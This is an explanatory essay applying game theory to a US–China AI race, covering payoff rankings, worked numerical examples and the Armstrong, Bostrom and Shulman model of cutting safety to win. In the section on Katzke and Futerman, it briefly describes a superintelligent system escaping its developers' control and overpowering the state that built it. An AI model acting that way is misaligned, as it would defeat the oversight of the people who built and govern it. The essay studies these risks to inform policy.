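# Game-theoretic models of AI arms races between states, and technological decoupling

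## States as players: the game theory this subject uses

An AI arms race between states is a competition in which governments, above all those of the United States and China, try to get ahead of each other in artificial intelligence. Economists and political scientists study such competitions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their main worry is that two states may each have good reasons to hurry, and may end up with an outcome both like less than if both had gone slowly. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of precautions such as testing and security. Restraint means developing AI more slowly than a state could, or with more precautions, and its strongest form is a pause. Modellers try to work out when a state gains from racing and when restraint can last.

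Technological decoupling is a reduction, by policy or choice, in the trade, components, knowledge and standards that two economies share in a technology. In AI, it includes American limits on chip exports and Chinese efforts to build chips and software without American suppliers. It affects the race by changing how fast each side can develop AI and how much each depends on the other.

### Reading a game

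A game has players, and each player has strategies, the courses of action open to it. A strategy is a single choice in the simplest games and a full plan for every situation that might arise in longer ones. Each combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and a player's payoff is a number for how much it values that outcome. The payoff includes everything the player cares about, which for a state might be prosperity, the safety of its citizens and the weakness of a rival.

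Two bakeries, Ash and Birch, are on the same street. Each must decide whether to open on Sundays without knowing the other's decision. Ash's owner would most like to have the Sunday trade to herself. Birch's owner would rather take Sundays off, provided he does not lose customers to Ash. The table ranks each owner's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Ash's payoff first.

| | Birch closes | Birch opens |
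|---|---|---|
| **Ash closes** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Ash opens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If Birch closes, Ash gets 3 by closing and 4 by opening. If Birch opens, Ash gets 1 by closing and 2 by opening. Opening is therefore Ash's dominant strategy, meaning it is a best response whatever Birch does. Birch has no dominant strategy, because he does better to close if Ash closes (4 rather than 3) and to open if Ash opens (2 rather than 1).

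A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To find one, go through the cells and ask whether anybody would want to move:

- Both close (3, 4): Ash can go from 3 to 4 by opening, so this is not an equilibrium.
- Ash closes and Birch opens (1, 3): both would want to switch, Ash to get 2 and Birch to get 4.
- Ash opens and Birch closes (4, 1): Ash is content, but Birch can go from 1 to 2 by opening.
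- Both open (2, 2): whoever closes alone drops to 1, so neither moves. This is the only equilibrium.

Both owners would still prefer the outcome where both close. Ash could promise to close, but Birch can see that she would gain by opening once he had closed. She lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes. A fine for Sunday opening would make her promise credible. If the payoffs represent amounts as well as ranks, any fine that lowers Ash's payoff from opening by more than 1 makes closing her dominant strategy, and Birch's best response is then to close too.

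The game depends on how each state ranks the same four outcomes, and analysts disagree over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game or a game of chicken.

### What states might be racing for

In the older sense, an arms race is a competition between states for superior armed forces, in which each side builds because the other does. One common explanation is the security dilemma, where what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. AI only partly fits this description, since much of what the United States and China compete over is commercial software that also has military uses. The term is therefore used loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, has no single definition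 of a race. Its editors cite another article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

It helps to model general AI capability, military AI and a possible decisive strategic advantage separately. General capability is how well a country's best systems perform across many kinds of work, from programming to scientific research. Military AI is the use of such systems in weapons, intelligence, planning and command. The two overlap a good deal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so closely integrated, and often so alike in function, that anyone monitoring a limit on AI would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Both uses also rely on the same hardware. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), at least seven university laboratories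 that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company whose processors commercial AI developers also want.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others for the long term. The state would have to turn its lead into power faster than rivals could copy it, sabotage it or deter its use, so having the best chatbot or drones would not be enough. The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most valuable tasks) could give a state this advantage over a nuclear power. A disarming first strike would have to work without a realistic test, against a defender who can add decoys, randomise its behaviour and disconnect its systems from networks. Fearon thinks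 even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

That is a strong argument about what the technology can do, but it isn't enough to predict how governments will behave. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Fear that a rival is close to a disarming capability could prompt an attack even if the capability is a fantasy. The payoffs that explain a decision in a model are therefore the ones leaders expected when they made it, and those expectations can be badly wrong.

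States' incentives in an arms race depend heavily on whether the race has a finish line. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914 had none. Each new battleship shifted the balance a little, and the other side could shift it back with the next year's budget, so a state that fell behind could still build more or negotiate. In a race with a finish line, whoever crosses first takes most of the prize, and the loser may never get another turn. A lead of a few months is worth a great deal near the line but rather little far from it. Threats to speed up if a rival does also lose force near the end, because no later round remains in which to carry them out.

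American politicians often talk as if such a line existed. President Donald Trump declared on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Yet nobody seems to know where the line is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. People would behave this way in an open-ended build-up, but also in a sprint towards a line they could not see. The two cases need different models, and it is impossible to tell from this behaviour alone which one applies.

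### One player, many companies

Treating the United States or China as a single player leaves out the companies that build AI systems, but there are decent reasons to do it. Two players with two strategies each produce four outcomes, which a reader can check by hand, while ten players produce 1,024. Governments also control the most important tools for dealing with other countries, since they sign treaties, license exports and command armies. Modellers can also borrow from work on competing firms or research teams. The algebra stays the same when states replace teams, although a state can use force, rarely disappears when it loses, and has no court above it that can reliably enforce a contract.

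The assumption that a state is a single player is weakest on who sets the pace of development. A payoff table with one American player cannot represent a country whose companies slow down while its president resists limits. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that in the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both said their companies had slowed internal development. Trump rejected Amodei's call for new guardrails and dismissed his existential warnings as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times.

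Companies also have rivals at home. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads commercial developers to cut corners on safety and security. If China stopped its work on AI, American companies would still have this motive because they compete with each other, so a bargain between the American and Chinese governments would relieve only part of the pressure.

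A government also cannot count on private actors to carry out its strategy. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. In 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with helping to send servers containing such chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty.

China, too, is less of a single player than it appears. Its developers include large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and most of them release their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours points out. Foreigners, including Americans, therefore share in China's progress. Qian adds that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another, and that outsiders often mistake the ambitions in central policy documents for capabilities.

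The single-player assumption therefore works best for decisions that only a government can make, such as whether to sign a treaty or deploy a weapon, and worst for the week-to-week speed of research. It can also make promises between states look firmer than they are. A government can commit to restraint only as far as it can observe and compel its companies. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has cautioned that even developers may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits.

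### What most of the models share

Most models of an AI race include a prize for being first, a disadvantage to being cautious, and a shared catastrophe. The prize is usually defined as how much better it is for a state to win the race safely than to see its rival win safely. Caution takes time and money, so a careful state is less likely to finish first. A shared catastrophe, such as loss of control over an AI system, harms every state no matter which one caused it. Arms races before nuclear weapons mostly lacked this last feature. For example, a carelessly built British battleship endangered British sailors but not German ones.

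Because these outcomes are uncertain, modellers work with expected payoffs: they multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values its own safe victory at 100, its rival's safe victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. The winner's advantage is then 60. If both states restrain themselves, let each have an even chance of winning and let the risk of catastrophe be 5 per cent. The expected payoff is

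0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5.

Now let the state race while its rival holds back. Its chance of winning, if no catastrophe occurs, rises to 80 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 15 per cent:

0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40) = 74.8.

Racing is the better choice, even though it triples the danger to everyone, including the racing state. It would become the worse choice if it raised the risk above about 24 per cent. That threshold depends heavily on how much the state minds losing. If the state valued the rival's safe victory at 80 instead of 40, restraint would yield 85.5, and racing would be worse at any risk above about 11 per cent. This gives only one state's best response to a rival that restrains itself. Finding an equilibrium requires repeating the calculation for a rival that races, then doing both calculations from the rival's side.

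### The United States and China in December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the United States is the leader, the state ahead in AI capability, and China is the laggard, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also gives scores of 65 for the best public American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method. In October the state-owned China Daily put the performance gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in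 Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Disputes over chips continue under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The status of the AI dialogue announced by the two governments in September is unclear. Senior Chinese AI figures have rejected the American executives' calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen,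 a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI.

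## Prisoner's dilemma, trust game or chicken: which game the race is

When two states each choose between racing and restraint, the four possible outcomes for either state are mutual restraint, mutual racing, lone racing (it races while its rival holds back) and lone restraint (it holds back while its rival races). Five rankings of these outcomes matter for AI.

| Game | Ranking, best outcome first | Nash equilibrium |
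|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Lone racing, mutual restraint, mutual racing, lone restraint | Both race |
| Trust game | Mutual restraint, lone racing, mutual racing, lone restraint | Both restrain themselves, or both race |
| Chicken | Lone racing, mutual restraint, lone restraint, mutual racing | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | Lone racing, mutual racing, mutual restraint, lone restraint | Both race |
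| Harmony | Mutual restraint, lone racing, lone restraint, mutual racing | Both restrain themselves |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game differ only in the order of their top two outcomes, but the difference matters for diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust game, that certainty would be enough for the state to hold back too. Many authors call the trust game a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

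Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In deadlock, both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. In harmony, restraint is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, so no agreement is needed.

### How the danger changes the game

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any published model. If both states show restraint, each gets 0. A state that races alone gains 10 at its rival's expense. Racing also creates a risk of shared catastrophe, and x is each state's expected loss from that risk when only one races. If both race, neither gains on the other, and each state's expected loss is kx. Each cell lists the state's own payoff first.

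| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −10 − x, 10 − x |
| **State races** | 10 − x, −10 − x | −kx, −kx |

Which game this is depends on when racing is better than restraint. If the rival holds back, racing is better when 10 − x > 0, that is, when x < 10. If the rival races, racing is better when −kx > −10 − x, that is, when (k − 1)x < 10.

| k | x | Lone racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Lone restraint | Game |
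|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −7.5 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 12 | −2 | 0 | −18 | −22 | Trust game |
| 1.5 | 25 | −15 | 0 | −37.5 | −35 | Harmony |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | −21 | −17 | Chicken |

With k at 1.5, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game and then to harmony as the danger rises, even though the prize for winning stays the same. Deadlock appears only if x is negative, which means a government expects speed to do more good than harm. At x = −4 and k = 1.5, each state gets a payoff of 6 if both race, and neither would want a treaty.

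The race is a game of chicken only if a second racer adds more danger than the first. In this example, x must be below 10 and (k − 1)x above 10, which is possible only if k is more than 2. Two careless projects with separate chances of failure would less than double the risk, so k would exceed 2 only for some other reason, such as each side cutting more corners because the other was close behind, or the rivalry leading to war. In chicken, a state that visibly commits itself to racing can make its rival give way, whereas in a trust game it makes the rival race.

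In the trust game at x = 12, a state's choice depends on the probability q that it assigns to its rival holding back. The expected payoff is −22(1 − q) from restraint and −2q − 18(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is at least as good when 2q ≥ 4(1 − q), or q ≥ 2/3. Racing against a restrained rival leaves the state 2 worse off than restraint would, while holding back against a racing rival leaves it 4 worse off than racing would, so it must think restraint at least twice as likely as racing. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome will therefore race if each is only 60 per cent confident that the other will hold back. At x = 15 the required confidence falls to one-third, because racing is less attractive against either kind of rival.

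### Fear and mistrust

The security dilemma helps to explain why states that would be content with restraint don't trust each other to show it. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on the offence-defence balance (roughly, whether it is easier to attack than to defend) and on whether outsiders can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can fall somewhat behind and remain safe. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its intentions. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when offence had the advantage and nobody could tell the two kinds of measures apart.

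When offence has the advantage, a state that shows restraint alone loses more. Suppose that at x = 12 it lost 40 instead of 22, because a rival that won could disarm it. The state would then need to be 92 per cent sure of its rival's restraint instead of 67 per cent, even though it values mutual restraint as much as before.

AI looks fairly bad on both of Jervis's tests, though the evidence is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that AI could find hidden missile submarines and so make a first strike more tempting, but they regard the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace as unknown. Telling offence from defence is difficult when the same models write commercial software and plan military operations. But Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect a project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly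 all cognitive tasks) to stand out from most civilian AI work, at least while it requires the largest data centres.

Even if a state could see what its rival was building, it would still have to guess why. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd's 2005 book, defines mistrust as the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation than return it. States that want only security have the payoffs of a trust game, while states that want to expand have those of a prisoner's dilemma, and the two can look alike from outside. In the example above, a rival that gained 20 from winning instead of 10 would get 8 by racing alone at x = 12, so it would race whatever the other state did. A state that wants only security would therefore hold back only if it were at least two-thirds sure that it wasn't facing such a rival. It would also have to believe that its rival was similarly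 sure of it, since even a rival that wants only security will race out of fear.

Kydd's remedy is a gesture that a state seeking security would be willing to make and an exploitative one would not. It has to involve a significant sacrifice, because both kinds of state would make a gesture that gave up little. He reads the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s, including unilateral troop cuts, as signals of this kind. By this standard, a speech in favour of AI safety gives a rival very little evidence of a state's intentions.

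### Why racing might be best whatever the rival does

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a prominent case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and he writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this kind of view:

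- States can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A state's security depends heavily on who that is.
- Some rival is racing or is likely to.

These assumptions imply that a state should race if its rival races. That is also true in a trust game, so the assumptions are not enough to make the race a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state also prefers to race when its rival holds back, which requires the danger it creates by racing to be small compared with what it gains. People who fear a Chinese race often leave out this second condition, although it determines which game they are describing.

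Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring a decisive advantage. Progress may be gradual enough that a state needs a very large lead to dominate others, and a rival slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. An advocate of racing can answer that AI might begin to improve itself, which could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. They reply that such fast progress would also make it more likely that no government kept control of the resulting AI. I doubt that reply ends the argument for racing, since a government that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control would still see a large prize.

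A different objection to the assumption that losing would be intolerable is that human extinction would be worse for a state than defeat. Katzke and Futerman nevertheless construct a case in which a state that cares only about its own survival builds superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China controls the system. Building is therefore safer for the United States. Fear of losing makes this a trust game, in which the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

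Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They add that racing can convince a rival that it has to race too. One objection is that the rival may race anyway, in which case restraint only lets it win. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain of this, because they consider such certainty unrealistic, but under their own payoffs, racing is the best response to a rival that races. Senior Chinese figures refused to slow down in 2026, which is a reason not to count on Chinese restraint, though it doesn't show that China is sprinting towards AGI.

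There are good reasons to think that racing adds danger, but they do not show how much. Advocates of racing argue that slowing down adds little safety, because researchers learn to align AI (to make it act as its developers and users intend) mainly by studying and using more capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability. They also point to dangers that alignment would not remove, such as a small group using obedient AI to seize power. Laws and treaties against those dangers take longer to make than a race allows.

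Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out how much danger it would take to change the game. In their model, published by RAND, two identical countries choose once and at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to managing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability s, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. One country's expected payoffs are then:

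| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | sA + (1 − s)B − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − s)A + sB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival accelerates, a country gains (0.5 − s)(A − B) by accelerating too, because it incurs c either way. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the country gains that amount minus c by accelerating. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − s)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust game.

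With the invented values from the first section (A = 100, B = 40 and s = 0.2), the dividing line for c is 0.3 × 60 = 18. If c is 10, lone racing yields 78, mutual restraint 70, mutual racing 60 and lone restraint 42, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, the same outcomes yield 63, 70, 45 and 27, which is a trust game.

Despite the paper's title, the model allows both games, and Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the quantities that would decide between them. Several of their assumptions also affect the result, as they acknowledge. One is that the cost c is the same whether one country races or both do, which corresponds to k = 1 in the earlier example. This rules out chicken for any positive cost, and they treat chicken as unrealistic. But if one racer imposed a cost of 10 on each country and two racers imposed a cost of 30 on each, a country would get 40 if both raced and 42 if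 it alone held back, so the game would be chicken.

The gap between A and B may also be smaller than it looks. A laggard that could easily copy the leader's work would lose less by coming second, so it would have less reason to hurry. Somebody always develops AGI in the model, so the two countries can slow the race but cannot both decide to stop. Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise models the American and Chinese paths to AGI as a series of strategic interactions.

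### Why the same assumptions might produce a trust game

Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if both are true, a race exposes even the likely winner to three dangers.

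The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The state could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then it would have had no reason to race. It could also try to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think would be nearly impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals could choose not to attack because they believed they might win, but that implies a close race with no time to spare for safety.

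Loss of control is another danger. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers could also overpower the state that built it. To get that far ahead of rivals that have advanced AI of their own, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. Lastly, whoever commanded the system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

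Katzke and Futerman conclude that, given these dangers, each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees a chance of just over 11 per cent that its rival will do the same. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing.

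That inference overlooks how much worse lone restraint is than mutual racing, which also affects the required confidence. Lone restraint would be terrible if it gave the rival a decisive military advantage. The paper's own example of the United States and China implies a threshold of 90 per cent. The example counts only the risk of losing control, so adding the risks of war and domestic tyranny would lower the threshold. If racing carried a 40 per cent risk of disaster in total, the United States would need to be 60 per cent sure that China would also show restraint, which is well below 90 per cent but still far above 11 per cent.

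Kydd's objection also applies to the assumption that states care mainly about survival, since a rival cannot tell whether it is true. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing usually present it as self-defence, but they quote Dario Amodei's hope that a coalition of democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner could easily take this as evidence that the United States wants more than security.

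Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arrive at a trust game by revising one set of payoffs three times. They ask readers to consider the order of the numbers, not their size.

| Step | Lone racing | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Lone restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning brings a smaller advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
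| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The game remains a prisoner's dilemma after the added danger. Once the prize shrinks, lone racing and mutual restraint are equally good, but racing is still never the worse choice, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. Only the last change produces a trust game. It raises the value of mutual restraint on the grounds that states could work together on safety and make rules they could check and enforce. A fair objection is that this counts the benefits of an agreement before showing that the states could reach one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the dangers to the winner give every leading state a reason to seek such an agreement, and that Cold War rivals cooperated substantially. They could have reached a trust game more simply. A lone racer also takes less care, so the added danger should have reduced its payoff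 too, and a reduction from 3 to 2 at the third step would have produced a trust game without any benefits from cooperation.

Suppose that mutual restraint means nobody builds the system, and that a state values this at 0, a safe victory at W and a catastrophe at −D. If a lone builder causes a catastrophe with probability p, the expected value of building alone is (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than mutual restraint if p is greater than W/(W + D), so p must exceed that threshold for the danger to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. The threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. It does not depend on how much the state would hate to lose. Fear of losing affects how sure the state must be that its rival will hold back, but it cannot turn the trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

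States in a prisoner's dilemma may still be able to sustain restraint if they interact repeatedly. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models developers, including states, that choose again and again whether to cooperate and share information. Young argues that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the gains from shared knowledge are large enough, verification is affordable, and punishment for defecting is credible. Fear of later punishment then gives a state a reason to cooperate as long as others do.

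Young's theorem is less secure than it sounds, because he only sketches a proof. The sketch relies on a result for games in which everyone observes every move, but audits in his model detect only 80 per cent of violations. His conditions are also in tension, because the harm that a player suffers from its rivals' progress must be large enough for punishment to work but small enough for the gains from shared knowledge to outweigh it.

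All these models give both sides the same payoffs, or at least the same view of the danger, but Washington and Beijing may not agree on the danger. Suppose that, with k at 1.5, one government puts the expected harm from a lone racer at 5 and the other puts it at 12. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would like mutual restraint best, but it will race because the first does. A president who thinks warnings of catastrophe are a hoax may put the harm at zero, or even below zero if he thinks speed does good on balance. If his rival also puts it below zero, the result is deadlock. Inspections could not make such a president hold back, because he would want to race even if he were certain that his rival would not.

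## Cutting safety to win: the basic race model

A state that races also has to decide how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model of that decision, which many later papers adapt. The model was written about teams of developers, but this section treats the players as states.

The model assumes that a competitor can move faster by dropping some of its safety precautions. Governments have made similar trade-offs with weapons. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give the example of President Dwight Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more likely, but Eisenhower knew that it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

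### The rules of the race

Each of n states has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each state also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A state's score is c − s, and the state with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's level of safety is s, that AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

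A state's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds the AI safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the winner's advantage as a share of the difference in payoff between a safe victory and a disaster. In the first section's example, e would be 0.6.

μ determines how much of a gap a state can close by cutting safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest state can catch up with the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 10, a state that gives up all of its safety closes only a tenth of the largest possible gap.

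### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that no state knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. All the states then face the same decision. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n.

To find the equilibrium, let one state reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε:

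- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because it now wins the races that it would have lost by less than ε.
- A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The total gain is εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

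s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, so every state chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two states and both μ and e equal to 1, each chooses s = 0.5. If both kept to complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, but a state that alone cut its safety to 0.9 would win 59.5 per cent of the time and get about 0.54. When both are at 0.5, each gets 0.25, and neither gains by moving alone, since cutting to 0.4 would yield 0.238 and rising to 0.6 would yield 0.243. As in a prisoner's dilemma, they end up worse off than under mutual restraint, here with half the payoff. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reach this point gradually, with each small cut prompting another.

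### When states know more

Suppose each state knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak state is unlikely to win, so it seldom suffers from the extra risk created by cutting safety. It therefore gives up more safety than a strong state does.

The exact solution for two states takes a few lines. Suppose that both set safety at a fixed fraction k of capability, so that a state's score is (1 − k)c. A cut of ε then helps as much as extra capability of ε/(1 − k), and it raises the chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ). Each extra win is worth se, or kce. The cost of the cut is ε times the chance of winning anyway, which is c/μ. Setting the two equal gives ke = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e). For n states the result is

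s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)),

again capped at 1.

If every state knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the strongest state and the runner-up matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), so it doesn't try to overtake when se ≤ Δ. The leader can therefore choose safety of Δ/e and still win, reaching complete safety (s = 1) once its lead is e or more. With no lead, it gives up all its safety. This is one answer to Qian's question of how large a lead would let the United States slow down, but nobody knows how to measure the American lead in these units.

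The next table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

| States | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout the model. A state that doesn't know where it stands has to decide whether to cut safety as if it had an average chance of winning. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to risk cutting safety.

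The first two rows show how the two kinds of knowledge differ. With two states, the winner's capability averages two-thirds of μ and the gap averages one-third of μ. At e = 1, a state that knows only its own capability sets safety at half that capability, so the winner's safety averages one-third of μ. A leader that knows the gap sets safety equal to the gap, which gives the same average. The two risks are therefore the same at μ = 1. At μ = 2, some leaders are ahead by more than 1, but they are already completely safe at 1, so the extra lead doesn't reduce their risk. Others are nearly level with a strong rival and take large risks, so the average risk is higher with public knowledge.

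This result is suggestive, but the model is very simple. The abstract of the 2016 version of *Racing to the precipice*, in *AI & Society*, adds the condition that the results would have to persist in more realistic models.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

Enmity raises the risk because it makes winning more valuable without increasing a state's expected loss from cutting safety. With two states and μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 per cent to zero when no state knows any capabilities, including its own, and from 67 to 42 per cent when every state knows all of them. When each state knows only its own capability, the risk falls only to 56 per cent.

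When states know only their own strength, the risk at μ = 1 falls only to 33 per cent as e shrinks towards zero. This is odd, because states that hardly care who wins should have little reason to take risks. With e at 0.1, the scores of all possible rivals lie between 0 and about 0.09, so a state can overtake many of them with even a tiny cut in safety. I would not rely on the model for friendly states in this case.

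Extra rivals usually raise the risk as well. When no state knows any state's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety improves a state's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But with five states, it would win without the cut only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the danger it creates. When all capabilities are known, more states mean a smaller average gap between the top two, so the leader has less room for caution.

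The exception, where extra rivals reduce the risk, arises when states know only their own capability and μ is high enough that the race is already fairly safe. Only weak states then take risks, and a weak state is less likely to win when there are more rivals. At e = 0.5 and μ = 3, going from two states to five raises the risk from 8 to 17 per cent, but at μ = 5 it reduces the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

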